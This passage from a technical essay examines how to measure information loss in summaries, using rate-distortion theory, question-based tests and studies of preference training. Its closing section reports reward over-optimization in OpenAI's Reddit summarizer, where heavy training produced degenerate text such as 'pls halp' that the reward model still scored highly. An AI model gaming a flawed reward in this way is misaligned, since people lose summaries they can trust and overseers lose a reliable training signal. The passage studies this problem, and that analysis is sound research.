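The Gaussian assumption can also make the estimate too high. For a given covariance and squared error, a Gaussian source needs the highest rate. If the embeddings aren't Gaussian, the true minimum may lie below the computed curve, and a good summarizer could in principle fall below the curve too. Another simplification lowers the estimate, because the calculation lets a summary have any embedding, although real summaries can produce only some of them.

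Technical choices also affect the height of the curve. Arda and Yener first averaged the embeddings of all the tokens in an article, but this made different articles look too similar and the curve was too low, so they switched to the embedding of a special token at the start of the text. The distance between a summarizer and the bound is therefore hard to interpret on its own, but comparing two summarizers processed in the same way is more informative.

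All three summarizers were trained on articles paired with example summaries, not on preferences, so the experiment can't show whether preference training moves a summarizer closer to the bound or further from it. Testing this would require running the same model before and after preference training, at the same set of rates, with a distortion measure that detects the omissions that matter. If the default summary became longer but the rate-distortion curve didn't change, that would point to length bias. Higher distortion at every rate would point to selection error. Nobody appears to have published this comparison yet.

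### Would the distance register a missing "not"?

Arda and Yener conclude from the third model's poorer score that squared embedding distance is a reliable distortion metric. The score shows that the metric can detect a summarizer trained on the wrong kind of data, but it is little evidence of whether the metric can detect the error in a well-written, on-topic summary that changes "did not cause liver damage" to "caused liver damage".

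Research on embeddings and negation gives reason for doubt. Most of it uses *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For embeddings scaled to length 1, squared distance equals 2 × (1 − cosine), so a cosine of 0.96 corresponds to a squared distance of only 0.08. Arda and Yener don't rescale their embeddings, so the conversion is only a rough guide to their measure.

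*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences about grants for scholars that are identical except that one adds "very well" to "may be available". Their cosine similarity is 0.96. Negating one of them raises the similarity to 0.98, so the contradictory pair scores as more similar than the nearly identical pair.

In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) audited a tool meant to flag rewritten instructions whose meaning has changed, which it does when the cosine similarity between the old and new versions falls below 0.60. It flagged none of the 56 rewrites that changed the meaning. One of them changed an instruction to withhold a study drug from participants with chest tightness into an instruction to administer it, with a cosine similarity of 0.96. Other rewrites deleted a constraint, which is closer to a summary that leaves out a side effect. The similarity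 scores separated these deletions from faithful rewrites no better than chance.

Part of the problem is that reversing an instruction may change one word, while a faithful paraphrase can replace nearly all of them. When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that kept just as many of the original words, the stronger embedding models did much better. One from the BGE family gave the paraphrase the higher similarity in 90% of comparisons on one task and 79% on another, where guessing would give 50%. So some embeddings do reflect negation, but a change of wording can easily outweigh it. The tests used short instructions and only ten pairs per condition. How one missing "not" in a 965-token article affects a BGE-M3 embedding remains untested.

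Even an embedding that captures side effects perfectly might give them too little weight. Reverse water-filling assigns bits to the directions that vary most across the dataset. In a news collection, those probably separate football from politics and court cases from weather. If the presence of a serious side effect mainly moved an article along a direction with little variance, like the third number in the example, the optimal compressor would give that direction no bits. Squared distance doesn't account for what a patient might do with the information, so a summary that omits the side effect could be close to the bound.

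### Defining importance, or measuring information

Other researchers have tried to formalize what a summary should keep. Peyrard (2019), in *A Simple Theoretical Model of Importance for Summarization*, represents a text as a distribution over *semantic units*, or atomic pieces of information. Let tᵢ be the share of unit i in the text and kᵢ its share in what the reader already knows. A good summary should favour units that are prominent in the text and unfamiliar to the reader. Together with a requirement that the information measures add up, this leads to

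importance of unit i ∝ tᵢᵃ / kᵢᵇ

where a and b set how much prominence and novelty count. The best summary is the one whose own distribution of units has the lowest KL divergence from this target. It balances three quantities: *relevance* to the source, *informativeness* to the reader, and low *redundancy*, meaning that the summary spreads its space over different units.

The trial report shows how much depends on the reader. Suppose a patient has seen advertisements for the drug and knows little about it beyond its benefit. Let a and b both be 1.

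| Fact | Share of the report | Share of what the reader knows | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main benefit | 40% | 70% | 9% |
| Serious side effect | 10% | 10% | 15% |
| Trial design | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| A patient's story | 30% | 10% | 46% |

The story ranks highest because the report gives it a lot of space and the reader hasn't heard it before. Peyrard suggests representing a reader's interests by setting kᵢ low for the relevant units, as if the reader knew even less about them, and this can change the ranking. Lowering the side effect's share to 1%, and splitting the amount removed between the design and the story, raises the side effect's importance to 71%. But someone first has to decide that the patient needs to know about side effects, a decision that the formula makes explicit and a preference score doesn't.

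Peyrard tested the idea on summaries from two competitions in 2008 and 2009, using single words as a crude substitute for semantic units. On ordinary summarization, the importance score had a rank correlation of 0.29 with human judgments of content, compared with 0.23 for the best existing measure tested. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.29 means that the score and human judges rank two summaries in the same order about 65% of the time. Relevance alone had a correlation of 0.21, and the other two components had about 0.1 each.

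In *COSMIC*, Darrin, Formont and colleagues (2024) score a summarizer without deciding which information matters. They use the mutual information between its summaries and the source texts, estimated from embeddings. They argue that nobody knows in advance what a reader will use a summary for, and that higher mutual information improves the guarantees for every classification task at once. COSMIC therefore treats higher mutual information as better, whereas rate-distortion theory minimizes it subject to a limit on loss.

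They prove that, for any question about the text, the lowest error rate a reader can achieve from the summary lies between two limits, neither of which rises as mutual information grows. Suppose the question is whether the trial found a serious side effect, and yes and no are equally likely. If the summaries carry half a bit of information about the reports, the error rate can't be below 11%, as with the weather record in the first section. If they carry a full bit, the lower limit is zero, but that bit might be about the patient's story, so the reader could still have to guess about the side effect.

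Mutual information can therefore miss selection error. If all four facts in the trial report were independent and equally uncertain, a summary that reported the benefit and the side effect would carry as much information as one that reported the benefit and the story. Mutual information also doesn't measure whether statements are true, so the summarizer from the previous section that gets 90% of results wrong would score as well as one that gets 90% right.

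The score is still useful for comparing summarizers. Darrin and colleagues ran classifiers on source texts and their summaries and checked how often the answers agreed. Mutual information had correlations of 0.56 to 0.63 with performance on four such tasks, about as good as established measures. They also used automated raters trained on human judgments. Mutual information correlated with ratings of whether a summary's content came from the source and included the main ideas, but not with ratings of grammar or comprehensibility. Darrin and colleagues warn that a summary people can't understand could still score well if it contains hidden patterns that identify its source.

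*Document Understanding, Measurement, and Manipulation Using Category Theory* measures distortion more directly, as the share of questions about the document that the summary doesn't answer.

### Natural-sounding text as a third quantity

A summary can preserve information and still read badly. Similarly, in image compression, the reconstruction with the lowest squared error may look blurred or artificial. Blau and Michaeli proposed measuring naturalness by comparing distributions, as Matsumoto (2018) recounts in *Introducing the Perception-Distortion Tradeoff into the Rate-Distortion Theory of General Information Sources*. By this measure, outputs look natural if, as a group, they are hard to tell apart from real examples, whereas distortion compares each output with its own original.

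In a place where 70% of days are dry, a forecaster with no information about each day's weather makes the fewest errors by writing "dry" every day, and is wrong 30% of the time. The record looks obviously fake because it never rains. Writing "wet" on a random 30% of days makes the record look natural but raises the error rate to 42%. Both records have a rate of zero, so the forecaster made the record look natural entirely by accepting more distortion.

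Matsumoto added this measure to rate-distortion theory, with separate limits on rate, distortion and the distance from natural output. A 2026 survey by Stavrou, Serra and Kountouris, *Rate-distortion-perception theory*, treats perception as a third fundamental axis of compression. In September 2025, Arda and Yener applied the theory to summaries in *Rate-Distortion-Perception Trade-off in Summarization*. They define a summarizer rate-distortion-perception function, give an algorithm for computing it, show how to estimate it from data, and report that it can guide the generation of better summaries. They also extend the theory to cases where the standard of naturalness differs from the source, which summaries require because a natural summary doesn't look like a full-length article.

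A rater's choice between two summaries combines these quantities. Suppose the rater's score for a summary is −d plus some points for fluency. One summary of the trial report states the benefit and the side effect clumsily, with a loss of 2.5 and no points for fluency. Another states the benefit and tells the patient's story smoothly, with a loss of 6 and 4.5 points for fluency. The second scores 1 point higher and so wins about 73% of comparisons. The rate would be the same whether raters noticed the missing side effect but minded the clumsy sentences more, or never noticed the omission.

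The KL penalty in preference training already does some of the work of a limit on naturalness. For any summarizer π and reference model π₀,

average KL(π(·|t) ‖ π₀(·|t)) ≥ KL(π_S ‖ π₀_S)

where π_S and π₀_S are the two models' outputs averaged over all documents. A small penalty therefore guarantees that the trained model's summaries, taken as a whole, still resemble those of the reference model. If the reference model writes fluently, the trained one mostly will too. Raters' rewards for fluency then add to a pressure that training already applies.

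## Counting the questions a summary no longer answers

A summary's distortion can be measured by counting the questions that the original document answers but the summary doesn't. If a document answers ten questions and its summary answers seven, the distortion is 3, or 30% of the questions. The three unanswered questions also identify the missing information, whereas the distance between the two texts' embeddings gives only a single score.

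Two papers from the research institute SRI International apply rate-distortion analysis to this count. *Document Understanding, Measurement, and Manipulation Using Category Theory* (Claypoole, Gong and colleagues, 2025) proposed the idea, and *Rate-distortion Assessment for Hierarchical Content Summarization* (Gong, Sur and colleagues, 2026) used it to test current language models.

### Turning a document into questions

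An *assertion* is a single statement, such as "the drug damaged some patients' livers". Each assertion is the answer to a question, in this case "What harm did the drug do?" A summary preserves the assertion if a reader can answer that question from the summary alone.

A language model arranges the assertions in levels. The top level is one sentence that summarizes the whole document, and the levels below it have sentences for the main parts, then for smaller parts. In the version that Claypoole and colleagues describe, the lowest level covers single sentences of the original or pieces of them. The model then writes one or more questions for each assertion.

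Overlapping questions would make some facts count twice. "The drug damaged the liver in older patients" and "the drug damaged the liver within a month" both include the liver damage. Claypoole and colleagues have a model split such a pair into three pieces that don't overlap: the drug damaged the liver, it did so in older patients, and it did so within a month.

The levels also suggest an order for cutting. Claypoole and colleagues call a summary *hierarchical* if it drops lower-level assertions before higher-level ones. A document with one main assertion and two supporting ones allows eight possible selections, including keeping none or all of them. Five are hierarchical, and the other three keep at least one supporting assertion without the main one.

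### The fewest words for a given number of answers

Suppose one level of the hierarchy has N questions and summary S answers k of them. Gong and colleagues define the distortion as

D(S) = N − k

They measure rate in words. If the assertions need R₁, R₂, and so on up to R_N words, sorted from shortest to longest, then the cheapest way to answer k questions is to state the k shortest assertions:

R(N − k) = R₁ + R₂ + … + R_k

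In the drug-trial example every fact took 10 words. Suppose instead that the lengths differ, and that each fact answers one question.

| Fact added | Words it needs | Total words | Questions unanswered, N − k |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| A patient's story | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Trial design | 9 | 15 | 2 |
| Main benefit | 12 | 27 | 1 |
| Serious side effect | 15 | 42 | 0 |

Each additional answer takes at least as many words as the one before, so the curve is falling and convex, like R(D). Gong and colleagues treat this curve as the ideal, and the gap between it and a real summarizer's curve as room for improvement.

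The resemblance to R(D) has limits. Gong and colleagues begin with the standard definition, a minimum of mutual information, but they calculate a word count for one document and one fixed list of assertions. Shannon's proof that no system can do better than R(D) doesn't apply to that count, and a real summary can use fewer words. For example, stating "the drug shortened colds" and "the drug damaged livers" separately takes eight words, while "the drug shortened colds but damaged livers" takes seven.

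Treating all questions at a level as equally important causes a bigger problem. The side effect comes last in the table only because it takes the most words to state. At 27 words, the ideal summary leaves only the side effect question unanswered, which is a loss of 4 under the importance weights from the original example. A summary that states the benefit and the side effect also takes exactly 27 words. It leaves two questions unanswered, so it counts as worse than the ideal summary, although its weighted loss is only 2.5.

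Gong and colleagues intend the hierarchy to account for importance, and they allow each level its own weight. If the benefit and the side effect were on the upper level, and each upper-level question counted three times, the summary with both facts would have a distortion of 2 and the one without the side effect would have a distortion of 3. But the right weights depend on the task, and the paper does not specify them. If the model puts the side effect on the lower level with the patient's story, no choice of level weights can rank it above the story.

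Under an example prompt in the paper, the model should write fewer, broader assertions of at most 28 words each. It should divide a part further only if it finds at least 80 to 120 words of distinct content or a clearly different rhetorical role. A one-sentence warning in a long passage could therefore disappear before the model writes any questions.

### Longer summaries that answer no more questions

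Gong and colleagues ran their test on QuALITY, a dataset of 300 English passages that average about 5,000 tokens. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 built the hierarchies and wrote multiple-choice questions. Each tested model then summarized passages at increasing lengths, and a smaller OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-mini, answered the questions from the summaries alone. Distortion was the share of questions GPT-4.1-mini got wrong.

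Larger models generally had steeper curves, meaning that they removed more distortion with each added word. The difference appeared mainly in long summaries. Below 300 words, the small models GPT-5-nano and GPT-4.1-mini did about as well as the larger ones. Above 500 words, the small models' distortion stayed roughly constant as summaries got longer.

Some curves even rose as the summaries got longer. GPT-4.1-mini, which was both a tested summarizer and the grader, wrote some longer summaries that left more questions unanswered than its shorter ones. Gong and colleagues suggest that inconsistent or invented statements in the longer text interfered with the grading. Another possible cause is that a model writes each summary from scratch, so a longer one can omit a fact that a shorter one included. The smaller models also had trouble reaching the longer target lengths.

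The plotting method of Claypoole and colleagues would hide such a rise. At each length, their operational curve shows the lowest distortion reached at that length or any shorter one. If a 400-word summary leaves 30% of questions unanswered and a 600-word summary leaves 35%, the curve stays at 30%. That suits a user who can choose the length, but a user who asks for 600 words gets the worse summary, as does one whose summarizer has learned to write 600 words because raters like long summaries. The unsmoothed curve is therefore better for studying length bias.

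Multiple-choice questions also make distortion look lower than it is. With four options, a grader that can answer 60% of the questions from the summary and guesses the rest will get about 70% right. *MaxIM* (Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026), a Google project on summaries that a model updates as it reads, corrects for this by adding a fifth option, "Insufficient information". A correct answer scores 1 point, the fifth option 0, and a wrong answer −1/3. Guessing at random among the other four options then scores 0 on average, so the summary above averages 60% whether the grader guesses or abstains.

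### What thirteen models keep at each length

In *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, Trienes, Schlötterer and colleagues (2025) use questions to study which facts a model drops first. They asked 13 language models to summarize documents in up to 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words. A good summarizer should drop the least important content first as the limit tightens, so the facts that remain in the shortest summaries show which content it ranks as most important.

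The documents were 200 abstracts of randomized clinical trials, 185 related-work sections from computational linguistics papers, 106 discussion sections from astrophysics papers, and 90 meeting transcripts.

1. GPT-4o reads summaries of the same documents at all five lengths. It writes questions that capture what summaries of each length typically include, and that most documents of that kind can answer.
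2. A clustering program groups questions with the same meaning, and the researchers merge the remaining duplicates by hand. This left 21 questions for the trials and 10 to 14 for each of the other sources.
3. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, answers each question from the original document and splits the answer into short factual claims. An answer about a trial contains 6.5 claims on average.
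4. A fact-checking model decides whether the summary *entails* each claim, meaning that the claim follows from what the summary states. The share of entailed claims is the question's *answerability*.

Suppose the answer to a question about a trial's side effects contains three claims: some patients had nausea, the nausea was mild, and two patients developed liver damage. A summary that mentions only mild nausea entails two of the three, so its answerability is 0.67. Splitting answers into claims gives credit for partial answers, but it gives the claim about liver damage the same weight as the other two.

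A *content salience map* is a grid with a row for each question and a column for each summary length. Each cell contains the average answerability over the documents that address the question. In the trial abstracts, the focus of the study and the condition being treated scored relatively well even in 10-word summaries. Study design and statistical significance appeared mainly in summaries of 100 words or more.

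Adverse effects appeared steadily in the summaries, although only 26% of the abstracts mentioned them. This is some evidence that summarizers don't routinely drop adverse effects, a question that later studies test more directly. The evidence is limited because the average covers only abstracts that report adverse effects, and any effect that a trial's authors left out of the abstract was also missing from the model's input. An average can also hide complete omissions. The cell would show 0.5 whether every summary covered half of the claims, or half of the summaries covered all of them and the rest covered none.

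With a 200-word limit, GPT-4o's summaries had an average answerability of 0.81 and Llama 3.1's had 0.71, which means distortions of 0.19 and 0.29 at about the same rate. Trienes and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o conveys information more efficiently. The gap could come from more concise writing, which fits more claims into the same space, rather than from a better choice of facts. Both models lost a good deal of information even though the abstracts average 290 words, so the limit left room for about two thirds of the text.

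Low answerability doesn't always mean low priority. A question about statistical results may take several figures to answer, while one short phrase can name the condition under treatment. A summarizer that gave both equal priority would still cover the condition first, because it takes fewer words.

The models were consistent in what they selected. When one model summarized the same trial five times, its agreement with itself was about 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Models didn't reliably agree more with models from their own family than with those from other families, and newer and larger models agreed more closely with GPT-4o-mini. In *What Matters to an LLM?*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) also used summaries of controlled length and again found that language models converge on consistent patterns of importance.

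In preference training, an LLM judge may not penalize a summarizer for omitting facts that both tend to treat as unimportant, even if different companies built the two models. This is an inference from the convergence, since neither paper tested judges.

### Do experts want the same facts?

Trienes and colleagues also asked 18 experts to rate each question from 1 (leave it out of a summary) to 5 (answer it among the first). Three physicians rated the trial questions, and five people rated each of the other sets. The researchers compared these ratings with answerability in the 200-word summaries, using rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. They describe the correlation as weak to moderate. Llama 3.1 70B had the highest average correlation across the four sources, at 0.35.

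Their detailed results make the picture less uniform. The last column below is for a baseline that selects content at random.

| Source | Experts with each other | Llama 3.1 70B with experts | GPT-4o-mini with experts | Random selection with experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| Clinical trials | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Related work | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
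| Astrophysics discussions | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.11 |

For meetings, these two models agreed with the experts almost as well as the experts agreed with each other. For related-work and astrophysics sections, the experts hardly agreed among themselves, so a low correlation with the models is hard to interpret. Clinical trials were the only source where the physicians agreed moderately well with each other but the summaries didn't match their ratings. On the trials, one model did slightly worse than random selection and the other only slightly better. The generous 200-word limit doesn't explain this, because scores from shorter trial summaries correlated with the physicians' ratings about equally well. The exact figures are uncertain because they come from three physicians and 21 questions.

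The models also rated the questions, following nearly the same instructions as the experts. The table shows some of the questions whose answerability from the summaries differed from the experts' ratings, with answerability converted to the same 1-to-5 scale.

| Question | Coverage in summaries | Model's own rating | Experts' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials: significant statistical results | 2.5 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
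| Trials: results of treatment and control groups compared | 3.2 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| Trials: implications and recommendations | 4.6 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Astrophysics: limitations of the study | 1.1 | 3.6 | 2.3 |

All three physicians gave the statistical results the highest rating, but the summaries covered the trial's implications more fully. One physician objected that readers should draw the implications themselves. A patient might reasonably prefer implications to statistics, so this is a selection error only for readers who share the physicians' priorities. One physician thought a summary didn't need to include the trial's limitations, while another would include them if there was room.

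In all four examples, the model's own rating was either closer to the experts' rating than its summaries were, or about as far from it in the opposite direction. GPT-4o's ratings of the trial questions correlated at 0.56 with the physicians' ratings, compared with 0.24 for its summaries. So asking a model what matters is a poor way to predict what its summaries will contain. Among the models with reported figures, the highest correlation between stated ratings and coverage was 0.56, for GPT-4o-mini. Stated ratings also varied when the researchers repeated the request, while coverage hardly changed. Trienes and colleagues recommend telling a model explicitly which content has priority.

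Newer work finds closer agreement with people. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Measuring Alignment With Reader Highlights Net of Position and Length*, used 120 web documents in which at least 12 people had highlighted passages for their own use. Both researchers work at Glasp, whose platform supplied the highlights. They asked models to rank sentences by importance and kept the top fifth. Because readers tend to highlight long sentences near the start, the researchers compared each popular sentence with others of similar length and position in the same document.

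GPT-5.4 kept popular sentences, those that many readers had highlighted, 18 percentage points more often than similar but less popular ones. For Claude Opus 5, the gap was 23 points. For a single human reader, tested the same way against everyone else's highlights, it was also 18 points. For a word-counting method from 1958, it was 9 points on a slightly larger set of documents. By this measure, a current model predicts what a crowd of readers will highlight about as well as one of those readers does.

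Nakayashiki and Watanabe call the conflict with Trienes and colleagues unresolved. They point out that highlights and expert ratings measure different things, and that the wording of the request matters. When GPT-5.4 was asked which sentences a typical reader would highlight, instead of which were important to keep, its advantage fell by about half. Ranking sentences is also closer to stating priorities than to writing a summary, and GPT-4o's stated priorities matched the experts better than its summaries did. The two results may therefore both hold, if models can identify what readers want but are less likely to put it in a summary. Settling this would require testing the same models on both tasks.

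*The Sum of All Summaries* (2026) compares models with human annotators using *PropAlign*, a method for grading how important each statement in a text is. Given one worked example and a task built around a summary, Claude Sonnet 5 picked out important statements nearly as well as the annotators, and the difference was not statistically significant. People outperformed every model at matching small units of the text with the summary.

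### Who writes the questions?

The test misses any omission that its questions don't cover. Suppose the model that writes questions about the trial report asks about the benefit, the design and the patient's story, but not about the side effect, liver damage. A summary with the benefit and the story leaves one question unanswered, while one with the benefit and the side effect leaves two, so the test would score the first summary higher even though it omits the side effect.

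The salience maps are especially open to this problem because GPT-4o derives the questions from summaries written by language models. If every summary leaves out who paid for the trial, GPT-4o has no basis for a question about funding. The maps can show the order in which models drop facts they sometimes include, but not which facts they always leave out. GPT-4o's score of 0.81 is likewise based on questions about what model summaries tend to contain.

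Gong and colleagues start from the document instead, which is safer, but GPT-5.2 condenses it before writing any questions. Their dataset, QuALITY, offers a possible check because it includes 2,523 questions written by people who had read the whole passages. If a summarizer did well on GPT-5.2's questions and badly on the human ones, the problem would probably be the choice of questions.

For a drug trial, it would be better for physicians or patients to write the questions before anyone sees a summary. They could also weight the questions, so that omitting the side effect lowers a summary's score more than omitting the story. The language models would then only have to grade the answers, which is a narrower task, and people could find grading errors by checking the text.

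The summarizer with the best question score isn't always the one a judge prefers. Jeong and colleagues trained several summarizers to read scientific papers in pieces while keeping a running summary of at most 500 tokens. Their method scored 66% on multiple-choice questions, and a rival, MemAgent, scored 53%. But when GPT-4.1 compared each method's summaries with an untrained baseline's, it judged MemAgent's more useful in 80% of cases and the new method's in 73%. GPT-4.1 favoured the new method when it compared the two directly, so their ranking depended on which summaries were compared.

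The same experiment shows that a count of retained facts can also mislead. A version trained only to preserve information kept an average of 63 supported claims per summary, compared with 54 for the full method. But that version scored only 50% on the questions, because its summaries contained fewer of the facts needed to answer them.

### Before and after preference training

All these experiments test finished models or train new ones on other rewards, so they can't show the effect of preference training. No published study appears to count how many questions can be answered from the same summarizer's summaries before and after preference training.

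Several papers come close to counting the questions a summary no longer answers. *Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization* (2025) compares summaries before and after preference training, but scores them only with ROUGE, which measures shared wording. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) compares summaries from supervised and preference-trained models, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The judge preferred summaries from both the supervised model and the RLHF model to those from the paper's own model, which was trained for factual accuracy. The judge's reasons showed that the winning summaries contained excessive detail, but a win rate doesn't measure whether that detail answered anything a reader would ask.

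Outside summarization, researchers already follow models from one training stage to the next. *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (Wangsajaya, Yu and Augenstein, 2026) tested four models after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO, and after reinforcement learning on checkable answers, measuring how they used the text supplied with a question. Supervised training made the models more likely to use long, fluent passages that resembled the question. The later stages strengthened or weakened this tendency depending on the training data. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) compares Llama and Gemma models after their original training and again after all later training. Such pairs are easier to obtain, but comparing them can't isolate the effect of preference tuning because the later training also includes supervised examples.

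A study comparing summaries before and after preference training could use the method of Wangsajaya and colleagues with a fixed list of questions, but it would need to report each question separately. If training lowered the answerability of questions about side effects from 0.6 to 0.4 and raised that of questions about recommendations from 0.4 to 0.6, the average would stay at 0.5 and a single distortion score would not change.

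## OpenAI's Reddit summarizer: what human comparisons rewarded

The 2020 experiment by Stiennon and colleagues is probably still the fullest published comparison of a summarizer before and after preference training. They relied on people's ratings instead of a fixed list of questions, but they examined the whole process, from the labelers' choices to the reward model and the finished summaries, and estimated how much of the improvement came from length.

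### Reddit posts and their summaries

Reddit users often end a long post with a short summary marked "TL;DR", for "too long; didn't read". Stiennon and colleagues started with a dataset of about 3 million such posts and kept 123,169 whose summaries had 24 to 48 tokens. This narrow range limited how much length could affect a comparison. About two thirds of the posts were about relationships.

OpenAI's researchers avoided training on news because simple methods already did well there. Their labelers even preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the human-written reference summary that comes with the dataset. In the 20 cases where this preference was strongest, the researchers found that 13 reference summaries omitted a key point and 10 included information that wasn't in the article.

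The experiment used models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. Labelers made 64,832 comparisons between summaries. *Diversity Augmentation of Dynamic User Preference Data for Boosting Personalized Text Summarizers* (2025) reports that 76 people made these comparisons, which covered 21,111 posts. About 44% of the comparisons were between a model's summary and the one the Reddit user had written, and about 41% were between two summaries from the same model.

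In an earlier project by some of the same researchers, labelers gave high ratings to summaries that the researchers considered poor. This time the team trained the labelers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and dismissed those who performed worst. On a test set, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than researchers agreed with each other (73%). The reward model therefore learned a standard that the researchers had taught the labelers, which may differ from what ordinary readers would choose.

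### An informal measure of loss

Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary as one that faithfully conveys the post to a reader who can't see it. This is an informal distortion measure, where the loss is whatever the reader would fail to learn or would misunderstand. To approximate that reader, labelers wrote down what they took each summary to mean before they saw the post. This exposed ambiguities that someone who had already read the post might overlook.

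The definition doesn't provide a number d(s,t). Labelers recorded which summary was better and how confident they were, but didn't estimate how much either one lost. The definition also didn't name a decision the reader had to make, so each labeler had to judge which facts were important. The instructions listed six qualities, roughly from most to least important: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, conciseness and style. They gave no fixed rule for trading one off against another, and the reward model had to combine all six into a single score.

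For the final evaluation, labelers also rated some summaries from 1 to 7 on separate qualities. A summary got 7 for coverage if it included all the important information needed to understand the situation, and 4 if it missed at least one important piece. The coverage ratings are closer to a distortion measure than the overall choices are, because fluent writing shouldn't raise them.

### Better coverage in longer summaries

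Labelers preferred the smaller feedback-trained model's summaries to the Reddit users' own in 61% of comparisons, versus 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. The figure for the larger feedback-trained model was about 70%. Labelers gave the highest overall rating to 45% of that larger model's summaries, 20% of those from the supervised model of the same size, and 23% of those the Reddit users wrote.

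Feedback training improved labelers' ratings of the summaries for coverage, accuracy and coherence. The largest gain was in coverage, or how complete the labelers judged the summaries to be.

One post came from a man who wanted tips for a date at the beach. The supervised model's summary mentioned the date, the beach and his questions about what to bring and do. The feedback-trained model added that this was his first ever date, that the couple would cycle there and that he was nervous and excited. It also ended with "Thanks!", which adds nothing about his situation. Its summary was 28 words long, three more than the supervised model's.

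To separate length from other differences, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the comparisons. It has the form

log-odds that A's summary beats B's = a_A − a_B + b ln(L_A/L_B)

where a_A and a_B are scores for the two summarizers, L_A and L_B are the lengths of their summaries, and b is the effect of length. Setting the lengths equal removes the last term. Length explained about a third of the gap between the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model and the supervised model of the same size. With length controlled, labelers would still prefer about 65% of the feedback model's summaries to the Reddit users' own.

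The third that goes with length isn't all length bias, because b also includes the value of any extra facts in the longer summaries.

Stiennon and colleagues also plotted preference against summary length. The feedback model did better than the supervised model at every length, so training had done more than make the summaries longer. But the plot showed labelers' preferences, which were also the target of training, rather than an independent measure of information loss. The coverage ratings come closest to such a measure, but the published length corrections don't include them, so it is unknown how much of the gain in coverage would remain at equal length.

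The models also summarized news articles without any training on news. The larger feedback model's summaries averaged 175 characters and received a mean overall rating of 5.25 out of 7, while the supervised model's averaged 127 characters and received 4.41. Each additional 100 characters was associated with a gain of 0.38 points for the supervised model and 0.87 for the feedback model. At those rates, the 48-character difference in length would account for between about a fifth and a half of the difference in ratings.

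### Testing the reward model with altered summaries

The researchers then gave the reward model pairs of summaries in which one was known to be better. The table shows how often the larger reward model scored that summary higher, and how often people chose it.

| Better summary | Worse summary | Reward model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Same summary with the people's roles reversed | 97.2% | Not reported |
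| Version that a labeler had improved | Version before the edit | 82.8% | 84.1% |
| Improved version, where the edit made it shorter | Version before the edit | 62.6% | 76.4% |

Reversing the roles leaves most of the words in place, so a score that only counts shared words would barely change. The reward model almost always detected the reversal, so it had learned something about who did what to whom, although this test doesn't cover omissions.

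The edits were a finer test because labelers changed as little as possible. When a labeler corrected "pining after a guy" to "pining after my ex" in one summary, the reward model's score rose by 0.69. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this means that about two thirds of raters should choose the corrected version. In another post, a friend had smashed the writer's phone. When a labeler corrected "lost a good friend" to "lost a good phone" in the summary, the score fell by 0.64, which means that only about a third of raters should choose the correction. Overall, the reward model scored the improved version higher nearly as often as people preferred it.

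That average combines different results for edits that lengthened a summary and edits that shortened it. Only about a quarter shortened it, judging from the detailed figures in the appendix, which differ slightly from those in the table. When an improvement added words, the reward model and people both favoured it 89% of the time. When an improvement removed words, people favoured it about three quarters of the time, but the reward model did so less than two thirds of the time. A summarizer trained on this reward would have too little incentive to cut unnecessary details.

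The reward model also scored the longer summary higher more often than the labelers preferred it. On pairs from the larger supervised model, labelers preferred the longer summary 57% of the time, and the reward model scored it higher 60% of the time.

Some artificial summaries exposed other weaknesses in the reward models. The larger model scored a post's title above the same title written twice in only 58% of cases, compared with 85% for the smaller one. But the smaller model failed another test. The researchers added "What should I do?" to summaries of posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. The smaller model scored the version with the question higher about two thirds of the time, probably because it had learned from the many relationship posts that good summaries often end with a request for help.

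### When a higher reward makes summaries worse

Such errors do little damage while the summarizer stays close to its starting point. *Over-optimization* happens when training optimizes an imperfect reward so heavily that quality falls even as the reward keeps rising.

Stiennon and colleagues tested this by training several summarizers against an earlier version of the smaller reward model, using different KL penalties. Light optimization improved the summaries, according to labelers. With more optimization, human preference fell further below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward became anti-correlated with human preference.

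The most extreme summarizer had a KL divergence of 250 from the supervised model, compared with 18 for the final model of the same size. Over a 48-token summary, a divergence of 18 means the trained model gives each token it writes about 1.5 times the probability the supervised model would, on average. A divergence of 250 means it gives each token about 180 times the probability.

Its summary of a post about a broken fridge began "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" Other summaries repeated much of the same wording, and many ended with "pls halp" or similar. That fits the smaller reward model's tendency to give higher scores to summaries that end with a request for help. The summaries still gave the rough gist of each post, but stock phrases took up much of their length.

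*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) uses a small example to show how a reward can be useful at first and harmful later. The example has three possible outputs, which could be three summaries of the same post.

| Summary | Starting probability | True quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

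The reward correctly ranks A above B but gives the highest score to C, the worst summary. Putting these numbers into the exponential solution for KL-penalized training gives the following results.

| KL coefficient β | Probability of C | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 0.05 | 5% | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.63 | 0.55 |

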